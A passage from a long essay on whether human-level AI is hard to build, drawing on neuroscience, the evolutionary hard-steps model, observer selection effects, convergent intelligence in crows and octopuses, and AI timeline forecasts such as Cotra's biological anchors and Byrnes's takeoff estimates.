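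He also acknowledged that human neurons may compute more than researchers assume, which could make a machine with human learning abilities harder to build. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. A good match required a network of five to eight layers, a figure also reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

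This result mostly affects resource difficulty. If one neuron does the work of a thousand artificial units, a network may need a thousand times as many units as the brain has neurons. But the same receptor does similar work in a vast number of cells, so engineers would have to describe it only once. They may not need to describe it at all, because Beniaguev and colleagues set a strict standard, similar to requiring a network to predict every voltage inside a pocket calculator. Such a network would be far more complicated than one that could add.

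### The brain's unexplained complexity

The argument that general intelligence is difficult to build starts from the features of brains that artificial networks leave out. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in maggots that has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and whose only known function is to signal how far the body has stretched. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and change how whole circuits behave for seconds or minutes. Molecules released from different branches of the same neuron can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, said that nobody would know where to put this in an artificial network.

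Even tiny nervous systems are hard to explain. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) reviews attempts to simulate *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. A 2024 model includes only 136 of these neurons, and the simulated worm can zigzag forward but can't learn. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* concludes that machines would need new computing paradigms to replicate people.

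The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks that comparing the brain with a machine is a mistake. In *The brain, in theory*, a summary of his 2026 book of the same name, he describes the brain as a self-organised community of living cells, not an optimised assembly of components. *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* adds that the genome contains no map of the brain, even at the level of whole areas. A mutation might make the entire brain larger or change how it folds, but it doesn't connect two chosen neurons.

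Brette also objects to treating synaptic strengths as parameters. In a model, a person decides which quantities to hold fixed during a run and which to leave adjustable, whereas a brain's synapses change constantly through its own processes and no outside user can set them at will.

This complicates premise 2, but it isn't an argument that AI will be hard to build, and Brette doesn't present it as one. If the brain, unlike an artificial network, has no sharp boundary between learning machinery and learned content, biologists can't always tell which of the two has tolerated a change.

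The success of language models also shows that machines can do without many of the brain's features. Transformers have no sense of time, as the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano told Paul Middlebrooks in *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (2025). They receive the words of a text all at once, each with a label for its position. If asked to wait ten seconds before answering, ChatGPT either answers immediately or runs a separate program to do the waiting. Buonomano finds it amazing how far AI has come while ignoring something so basic to brains. Zador told Middlebrooks in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024) that transformers resemble very little that he expects to find in the brain.

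### Aircraft and fusion reactors

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, replied to arguments from complexity in general by observing that evolution usually produces complicated, mysterious and efficient designs, even when a simple and wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well. If a plain network ten times the size of a human brain would be generally intelligent, human brains would still look the way they do, because feeding ten times as many neurons would take too much energy and natural selection doesn't favour designs for being easy to understand.

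The brain would almost certainly be complicated whether general intelligence is easy or hard to build, so its complexity is weak evidence about the difficulty. If the probability of a complicated brain is 0.95 in the easy case and 0.99 in the hard case, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, and seeing such a brain lowers the probability that general intelligence is easy to build from 50% to 49%.

Kokotajlo's main example was flight. In 1900 a sceptic could have pointed out that birds flap, constantly adjust their feathers and soar for hours, and that nobody knew how they did it. Kokotajlo guessed that all this mattered less than an engine's power-to-weight ratio. An assistant collected the figures after he had begun writing, and found that powered flight began at about the time when engines matched bird muscle on that measure. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiments determined who flew first,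 but not in which decade.

Design details still mattered a great deal. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Samuel Langley's engine of the same year produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 95 kilograms, nearly four times as much power for its weight. But Langley's aircraft crashed on both launches that autumn, probably because its structure was too weak. The Wrights, who had spent years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests, flew nine days after the second crash. Implementation was hard enough that a well-funded team with a better engine failed, but this difficulty did not delay flight for long.

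Kokotajlo also thought that a much stronger engine would let almost any simple design fly, and he sketched a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable, and Kokotajlo admitted the mistake. More power makes some problems easier, but it does not make a craft easier to stabilise.

Another reader offered fusion as a counterexample. Stars prove that fusion can produce energy steadily, but nobody runs a commercial fusion power plant about 70 years after physicists built the first tokamaks, reactors that hold hot gas in a magnetic ring. An optimist in the 1950s could have argued that only temperature, pressure and control of the gas matter, and that stronger magnets would solve any remaining problem.

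Engineers could match a bird's muscles but not a star's gravity. The sun also fuses its fuel so slowly that a cubic metre of its core releases only about 280 watts. A fusion power plant has to fuse its fuel much faster and at roughly ten times the temperature, so the sun is a poor guide to how hard the plant is to build.

Supercomputers already exceed Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to match a brain, so in that respect brains resemble birds more than stars. But Kokotajlo chose power-to-weight ratio as the key variable for flight knowing that aircraft had succeeded, and nobody yet knows whether computation plays the same role in general intelligence. He considers the case of flight only weak evidence and would like to see a study of many attempts to build something that nature already had.

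Kokotajlo thinks an argument from complexity could be sound, but only if it shows that some property of the brain is probably necessary for powerful AI. It must also show that engineers won't work out how to reproduce that property fairly soon after they can build and train brain-sized networks.

Energy efficiency fails the first condition, because a machine that used a thousand times more power than the brain's roughly 20 watts could still be useful. Neuromodulators might meet it, but nobody knows. Quanta Magazine reports that Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University improved learning in artificial networks by making their neurons fire at different rates. This shows that biological detail can help networks learn, but not that they need it.

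Learning from little data is a stronger candidate, because some jobs don't generate much data and researchers have worked on the problem for decades. Kokotajlo took this argument seriously but wasn't convinced. Later in 2021, a system called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from two hours of play each and outscored human testers on the typical game. But games are a narrow test, and Patel's doubts about language models suggest the wider problem remains.

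Byrnes's distinction between understanding a mechanism and reproducing its function helps explain why the first condition is so hard to meet. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. A researcher can hardly tell whether a feature of a worm's neuron is a side effect or helps the worm in a situation that arises once in five generations. Human intelligence is a clearer target because people know that it includes holding conversations and inventing technology. On this view, the failure to simulate *C. elegans* is weak evidence that AI will be hard.

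He reasons similarly about glial cells, which surround and support neurons. Removing them would probably disrupt many of the brain's computations. But he guesses that if glial cells had never existed, evolution would have produced circuits that did the same things.

This makes it plausible that engineers can ignore most of the brain's complexity, but they still have to find out which part they need. A definite target lets them recognise success, but it doesn't guarantee the gradual feedback that makes tuning easy.

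## What the evolutionary record shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without a target, by keeping random changes that helped animals survive and reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a blind process could do this, engineers should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide the argument into steps: evolution produced human intelligence, so it was not too hard for evolution to produce; it is therefore not extremely hard for engineers to produce; and engineers will therefore probably succeed before too long.

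The argument applies mainly to the difficulty of discovering a design. Blind search can find a design only if working designs are fairly common or a path of small improvements leads to one, and either would help engineers too. Evolution also had to tune the details, but it did so in the same process that found the algorithm, so its record can't show how hard the tuning was by itself.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard general intelligence is for people to build, because people can use theory and foresight. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. But evolution had far more time and far larger populations to experiment with, so some designs may be easier for it than for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that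 anyone confident enough that engineers can solve even extremely hard problems doesn't need the evidence from evolution.

The claim that intelligence was not too hard to evolve is less secure, because the people who make it are a product of that evolution.

### Why human existence proves little

Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however hard that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions.

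Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ develops human-level intelligence. Every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced such intelligence in its own past.

Ngo accepted this objection in *How hard is implementing intelligence?* He thought human existence counts against only two extremes: that intelligence is so hard that it was unlikely to arise on any planet, and that it is so easy that it should have arisen several times on Earth. If the universe is infinite, even the first extreme is possible, since any event with a nonzero chance will happen somewhere.

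### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the selection effect. Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence evolves easily, one in ten of them develops a civilisation, for a total of 100,000. If it is hard to evolve, one in 100,000 does, for a total of ten. Someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, and then considers the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth.

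According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from a reference class of observers, such as all members of civilisations. Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, every member of that class lives on a planet where it evolved. Finding that it evolved on our planet therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that intelligence is easy to evolve stays at 50%.

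Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. If all civilisations are about the same size, the easy hypothesis implies 10,000 times as many observers as the hard one, so its probability rises to 99.99%.

Shulman illustrates the second assumption with a radio show that flips a coin to decide whether to call one random telephone number or 100. A person who gets a call should suspect that the show made 100 calls, because they were then 100 times as likely to get one. But that person existed before the coin flip. It is less clear that someone can reason the same way about being born, since they did not exist beforehand.

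The self-indication assumption can also overwhelm almost any other evidence. If only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ evolves intelligence under the hard hypothesis, the assumption would still favour the easy one even if biologists found evidence favouring the hard one by a trillion trillion to one. It even implies that anyone who gives some probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little data.

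However, the assumption favours only up to a point the view that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence evolved quickly and almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens.

Anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption has to look at the details of the evolutionary record. Under the self-sampling assumption, these details can be evidence, because observers are certain to find only the innovations that led to them. If sonar evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations, finding it on Earth favours the second figure by 100 to 1. The timing of human evolution and the abilities of other animals can also be evidence in this way.

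### Hard steps and the time that remains

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of humans' appearance on Earth suggests intelligence is rare. Biologists can't predict how long intelligence should take to evolve on a planet like Earth. The typical time could be a million years or many trillions, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the lifetime of the Sun. If it were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that the Earth is one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

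Carter's model attributes the delay to hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If one step takes 100 billion years on average and planets stay habitable for six billion, most planets never complete it. On those that do, the step is about equally likely to happen at any point in the six billion years.

Several hard steps therefore behave like darts thrown at random at a line. If *n* darts land on a line of length *T*, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of

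*T*/(*n* + 1).

The last gap is the time between the final step and the end of the habitable period. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the equivalent result that the final step happens, on average, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the available time.

Ngo rounded the Earth's habitable period to six billion years, of which 4.5 billion have passed. Setting 6/(*n* + 1) equal to the remaining 1.5 gives *n* = 3. This is only a best fit, because random darts are rarely evenly spaced. The chance that all *n* steps are complete after 4.5 of the six billion years is 0.75ⁿ:

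| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of finishing at least this early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.38 | 1.3% |

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) puts the Earth four-fifths of the way through its habitable period, which gives a best fit of four steps and a 95% range of 1 to 16. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that a longer habitable future implies proportionally fewer steps. With 4.5 billion years elapsed, the best fit is 4.5 steps if one billion years remain and about 2.4 if 1.9 billion do.

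The model rules out hundreds of hard steps, but it places no limit on how hard each one was. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who must pick five locks within an hour. The three hardest normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In his example of a successful hour, the three slowest locks took 15, 17 and 19 minutes, and nobody could tell from these times which was the 100-hour lock.

For an engineer, it matters more which evolutionary steps were hard than how many there were. The usual candidates include the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and complex cells. An engineer who already has computers can skip all of these. If they account for most of the hard steps, then few hard steps occurred in the evolution of brains.

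Shulman and Bostrom mention a case the model can't detect. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but the first design to appear is usually a dead end that fills the available niches and keeps out better designs. Intelligence would then be rare even though its timing looked normal on the planets where it evolved. Engineers could get stuck in the same way, though they can abandon a poor design more easily than evolution can.

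### The 2025 challenge

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason why people would have appeared late if intelligence was easy to evolve. Earth scientists have a possible explanation: the planet's environment could not have supported people earlier.

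Oxygen is the clearest example. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53–59% of the present level. The atmosphere seems to have reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or about 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen before they could evolve, though much less of it.

Supporters of hard steps argue that an innovation that evolved only once must have been improbable. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first species to make the change may have taken all the available space and prevented others from following, or other species may have made it and died out without a trace. For instance, the ancestor of plants and most algae acquired its photosynthetic machinery by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once,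 until they found an amoeba whose ancestors did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of this kind are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but don't claim to have refuted it. They acknowledge that their five main candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years.

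Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. Watson adds waiting periods, such as the time that oxygen took to build up, during which the next step can't happen. If these periods add up to Δ, the average time of the last step becomes

(*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1).

The best fit falls from three steps to two with Ngo's figures and a total wait of 1.5 billion years. Watson's figures give between two and three steps, including the emergence of humans. Watson considers that step unlikely because a species capable of technology could apparently have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

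Astronomers may be able to test the two models. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should eventually develop atmospheres rich in oxygen. Watson expects astronomers will almost certainly find no such atmospheres. A planet can also produce oxygen without life, so astronomers would need to look for gases such as methane alongside the oxygen.

If Mills and colleagues are right, the late arrival of humans is no longer a reason to think that intelligence is rare. But oxygen explains only why large, active animals took so long to appear. It doesn't show how hard it was for human brains to evolve from theirs, and Watson's question about the past 500 million years remains mostly unanswered.

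### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is evidence that the ability wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields. Humans and crows last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

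Crows would be weaker evidence if they had inherited the crucial brain circuits from that shared ancestor. Mammals, birds and reptiles all process sensory signals with three types of excitatory neuron. One receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and the last sends the result to other parts of the brain. Harvey Karten concluded in the 1960s that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit. Luis Puelles later argued that it had evolved separately, because it grows from different parts of the embryo's brain in birds than in mammals.

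Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues marked newly formed neurons in chick embryos at several ages and later checked where they ended up. The neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first in the bird circuit most often compared with the neocortex, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The circuits also grow from different regions, as Puelles had found, so the researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and became alike because they do similar work.

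*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. The excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus had diverged. Bastienne Zaremba, one of the researchers, said in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that evolution can build the same circuits from different cell types. This large-scale degeneracy supports Ngo's view that a working brain doesn't require one exact set of parts.

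The separation isn't complete. All three papers found that inhibitory neurons are very similar in birds and mammals, and *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* found that similar DNA sequences control which genes these neurons use. Birds and mammals probably inherited these neurons from a common ancestor. Dravet syndrome shows that brains tolerate less error in inhibition than in most other settings, so the shared part of the circuit may be one of the harder parts to get right.

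A lucky design in a common ancestor could also have made later intelligence possible without any visible effect at the time. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. Similarly, crows, octopuses and people all inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Because of the selection effect, we would see such shared features however unlikely they were to evolve.

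Convergence therefore rules out some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but not all. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to intelligence being easy to evolve, 15% to an obstacle before the first nervous systems, 20% to one between them and crow-like intelligence, and 15% to one between that and human intelligence. If convergence rules out the middle obstacle, the probability that intelligence is easy to evolve rises to 50/80, or 63%. These figures are invented, but the real change is also likely to be moderate, because convergence doesn't rule out the earlier and later obstacles.

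### The last step to human level

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show how hard the final obstacle was. A crow's brain may also work in a way that can't be extended much further. Similarly, chess programs beat every human player, but their methods don't lead to general intelligence.

The lack of a second human-level species isn't strong evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from following. Humans already dominate the niche for tool users, and they may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. On this view, most civilisations would be alone on their planets even if intelligence evolved easily.

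Ngo suggested that other clever animals stopped short of human-level intelligence for reasons unrelated to how their brains work. Birds can't carry large brains, dolphins have nothing like hands, and octopuses lack complex social groups. Apart from apes, elephants were the only animals Ngo could think of with all three advantages, and they are very intelligent. This makes dead ends seem less common among mammals, but elephants didn't reach human level, and a single example is weak evidence.

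### Six million years since the chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, or 0.1% of the Earth's habitable period. According to Ngo, either the change from ape-level to human-level intelligence requires few steps, or evolution moved unusually fast.

Ngo had some sympathy with the view that the hardest part of intelligence to build may be the ability to see the world as made of objects with distinct properties, which most mammals seem to have. On this view, abstract reasoning could be a simple extension of that ability. Mills and colleagues add that other animals also use tools, communicate and learn from earlier generations, so people may differ from them mostly in degree.

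But fast selection is also plausible. Intelligence helped people hunt together and use tools, and it may have set off an arms race in which each generation had to outwit slightly cleverer rivals. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that increases a person's number of children by 1% takes roughly 2,000 generations to spread to everyone, if chance doesn't eliminate it early on. Six million years is about 240,000 human generations, so about 120 such mutations could have spread one after another, and many more if they overlapped.

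The six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split are too short for several hard steps. If there were three hard steps and the last was the emergence of humans, the chance that either of the others also fell within that period is about 2 × 6/4,500, or 0.3%, taking Earth's age as 4,500 million years. Shulman and Bostrom similarly infer that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

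One such step could still have been extremely improbable, and the short interval since humans split from chimpanzees and bonobos, about six million years, is no evidence against this. The step may have been possible in many kinds of animal for hundreds of millions of years before the split. The length of the interval depends on which of our relatives survived. If chimpanzees and bonobos had died out, people would compare themselves with gorillas and use a longer interval.

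A step can also be improbable for evolution but easy for an engineer. If it required three mutations that were useless separately, evolution might have taken a very long time to produce all three, while an engineer who understood their purpose could add them all at once. The interval gives some reason to expect that the difference between an ape's brain and a human's is small, but a small difference can still be hard to identify.

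### Error tolerance and the selection effect

Error tolerance is easier to study than the probability that intelligence evolves. Researchers can measure error tolerance repeatedly in living brains and create disturbances that never occur in nature, but they have only one planet's history from which to estimate the probability.

However, a selection effect can also apply to the brain's tolerance of ordinary noise and injury. An algorithm that couldn't run on noisy cells would never have produced observers, so every civilisation would find that its own brains were robust, even if most algorithms its engineers might try were fragile. Under the self-sampling assumption, this tolerance would be nearly as uninformative as the fact that intelligence evolved at all.

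The ferret rewiring experiments mostly avoid this problem, because people would exist whether or not a ferret could learn to see with its auditory cortex. But ferrets and humans inherited the cortex from the same early mammals, so an unusually adaptable design in that ancestor could explain the tolerance of both. Similar experiments on octopuses would be a more independent test, because their large brains evolved separately from ours.

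## What the inference does to AI timelines

Even if the evidence from brains did show that tuning is easy, this would bring human-level AI closer only if tuning is part of what is delaying it, which is premise 4. If something else that human-level AI needs will take longer, easier tuning won't make it arrive sooner.

### The later of two dates

In a simple model, researchers need *D* years to discover an algorithm for general intelligence and then *T* years to tune it. Meanwhile, chipmakers and investors need *C* years to provide enough computation. A working system arrives after

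max(*D* + *T*, *C*)

years, which is the later of the two dates.

If discovery takes 30 years, tuning 15 and computation 40, the system arrives in year 45. Someone who then learns that tuning will take only 3 years might expect it in year 33. But there won't be enough computation until year 40, so cutting 12 years of tuning brings the date forward by only five. The saving depends heavily on when the computation arrives:

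| Enough computation in year | Date with 15 years of tuning | Date with 3 years of tuning | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 33 | 12 |
| 40 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The evidence from brains also falls well short of proving that tuning takes 3 years rather than 15. With the rough likelihood ratios suggested earlier for unusual kinds of tolerance and for sensitive genes, a forecaster who began with a 50% probability on 3 years would end at 58%. If enough computation arrives in year 40, this shortens the average forecast by about five months, from 42.5 years to 42.1. If computation is no obstacle, the average falls from 39 years to 38.

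The model assumes that engineers can tune a design before they have enough computation to run it at full size. If they can't, tuning starts only when both the algorithm and the computers are ready, and the date becomes max(*D*, *C*) + *T*. In the example, that is year 55 with slow tuning and year 43 with fast tuning, so easier tuning saves the full 12 years.

Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases. Wen and colleagues could predict good settings for their largest models from smaller ones. But until 2022, according to Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), developers divided their computation badly between making language models larger and giving them more data. The mistake probably mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it took many expensive runs.

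Computation also speeds up research. In *How hard is implementing intelligence?*, Ngo gave this as one reason to expect that the first general intelligence will need far more processing power than an efficient design would. People with more computers can try more ideas, so a smaller *C* can also reduce *D* and *T*.

### Ngo's long wait for ideas

Ngo thought that tuning would be fairly easy and still expected a long wait. He put his median for transformative AI at about a third of 200 years, or 67 years, and sketched a distribution that he said he hadn't thought through a great deal:

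| Years after 2018 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 10% | 10% |
| 20–40 | 20% | 30% |
| 40–60 | 20% | 50% |
| 60–100 | 20% | 70% |
| 100–150 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The cumulative probability across these bands reaches 50% at 60 years, slightly before his stated median. The later bands are wider because he thought a very uncertain forecaster should give less probability to a period of fixed length the further away it is.

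The tolerance argument cannot have changed these figures much. If Ngo had expected tuning to take ten years longer, his median would have risen from 67 years to at most 77, a small shift compared with the 130 years between his 10% and 90% points.

Ngo expected discovery to take up most of the time until general intelligence, because he thought researchers first had to make concepts such as abstraction precise. He also cited Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, who saw very little progress towards general intelligence in the previous ten years.

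But Google researchers had already published the transformer in 2017, a year before Ngo wrote. Developers then made transformers much larger, gave them more and better data, and trained them to reason at length before answering. Many of the abilities Ngo had in mind appeared without anyone first writing down a definition of abstraction. If the probability in his first band is spread evenly, he gave transformative AI only about a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Whether or not today's systems qualify, he seems to have overestimated *D* much more than *T*.

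In the same essay, Ngo also notes evidence pointing the other way, observing that scientific ideas guided by experiments have usually done better than armchair theorising, and that measured performance drives deep learning.

### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes made a much stronger claim in 2025. He estimated that an algorithm like the brain's would need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at essentially everything. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, which by his reading allows millions of person-years for the same gap. In calendar time, he expected the gap to last between zero and two years.

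Byrnes expected training to take about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. On this view, the computation is already available, and nearly all of the remaining time is for discovering the new algorithm, which he guessed was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes's reasons concern how the two kinds of system learn, and have little to do with error tolerance. Language models begin by imitating human text, so they become impressive quickly, but Byrnes thought they would struggle to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. He compared it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above any human takes little more.

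Byrnes also asked what could slow progress after the first impressive results. He couldn't think of an obstacle that would let a system do remarkable things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

A critic suggested that the brain's design might combine, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works by small improvements, so each innovation was probably useful before the others existed. A machine with eight of them might be impressive and still need years of work on the other 12. The genome, though small, has plenty of room for 20 innovations, so its size isn't evidence against this suggestion.

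Byrnes replied that a brain-like system missing any essential part would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive. This is plausible, but it makes his estimate less useful for judging premise 4, because the 30 person-years cover only the work left after the first impressive results. Byrnes says that most of the work comes before then, and some of that earlier work would be tuning.

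Other readers questioned his claims about hardware and dates. One pointed out that if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes of memory. That is more than 3,000 times what a top gaming graphics card holds, though nobody knows whether a machine needs a separate number for every synapse. Another reader saw no reason to expect a new algorithm within ten years if language models fail, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for decades without finding it.

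A third reader replied that experiments have become cheap. A training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime (very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations) cost around $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected it to cost $30,000 in 2030. But the reader thought that cheap computation and more investment would not by themselves justify a probability above about 25% for the next ten years.

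In February 2026, Byrnes still expected a new kind of AI and a sudden takeoff, and he had looked for evidence in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% more efficient each year.

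One of his examples is nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests one way to divide the 600-fold saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

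Byrnes takes this history as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best version of an idea, and that they would do the same with a brain-like algorithm. In the table, tuning the learning algorithms accounts for roughly a quarter of the saving on a logarithmic scale. Making that part effortless would have helped, but the cheaper chips and better data would still have taken time. The table's factors are guesses, however, and they describe the cost of reaching an old level of performance, not the work of reaching a new one.

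### Forecasting from the brain's computation

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast based on biology in 2020. She ignored most of these questions and estimated only when there would be enough computation to train a system as capable as a person. To estimate how much that would take, she used several "biological anchors". The most natural was the computation a human brain performs, adjusted for how far ahead the system must learn to plan. Another was all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution, nearly all of which came from nematode worms.

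Cotra then projected the growth of effective computation, which is the computation available for a training run multiplied by a factor for how efficiently algorithms use it. She forecast when effective computation would reach the requirement, and her dates centred on the 2050s.

In the two-date model, this is a forecast of *C*. Cotra allowed for steady improvements in algorithms and occasional breakthroughs, but mostly assumed that researchers would have a working design by the time they could afford to train it. If so, even a conclusive tolerance argument wouldn't change the date. Kokotajlo's comparison of aircraft engines with bird muscles relies on a similar assumption.

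Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, rejected the method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and a smooth trend in efficiency doesn't describe that change well. He also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then, so the predicted date should be earlier.

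Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in the February 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra's model implied. Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had expected the efficiency of algorithms to rise by 30% a year, but it tripled every year. On a logarithmic scale, this error explains about three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates.

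An error of this size has a large effect because growth compounds. Alexander describes the distance to general intelligence as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, that takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She assumed slower progress for general intelligence because researchers can't improve directly on a task that no system can yet do. Alexander concludes from later research that progress should instead be faster, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with most of the simple improvements already made, while the most advanced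 systems still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

However, much of the faster progress may not have come from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that other innovations contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. Much of the rest comes from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with model size.

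Suppose, as Byrnes does, that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and makes no other changes to their algorithms until 2025, while the transformer's advantage grows tenfold because models get larger. A common method of measuring algorithmic progress would show a tenfold improvement over those seven years, even though nobody improved the algorithms during that time.

Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm improved by about 30% a year, the same rate Cotra assumed for algorithms as a whole. Cotra's forecast date was still too late, because better data and the growing advantage of transformers also made systems more capable. But if Byrnes is right, the unexpectedly fast progress came mostly from one early discovery, more computation and better data, rather than from unexpectedly easy tuning.

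Alexander thinks that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had arrived by early 2026. The closest was the reasoning models of 2024, which do more computation before they answer. He considers this too small a change to explain Cotra's error, but critics replied that it was exactly what Yudkowsky had meant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the critics some support. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Yudkowsky's claim that the 2050s were too late looks correct whichever side is right about reasoning models.

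### The forecasts of November 2026

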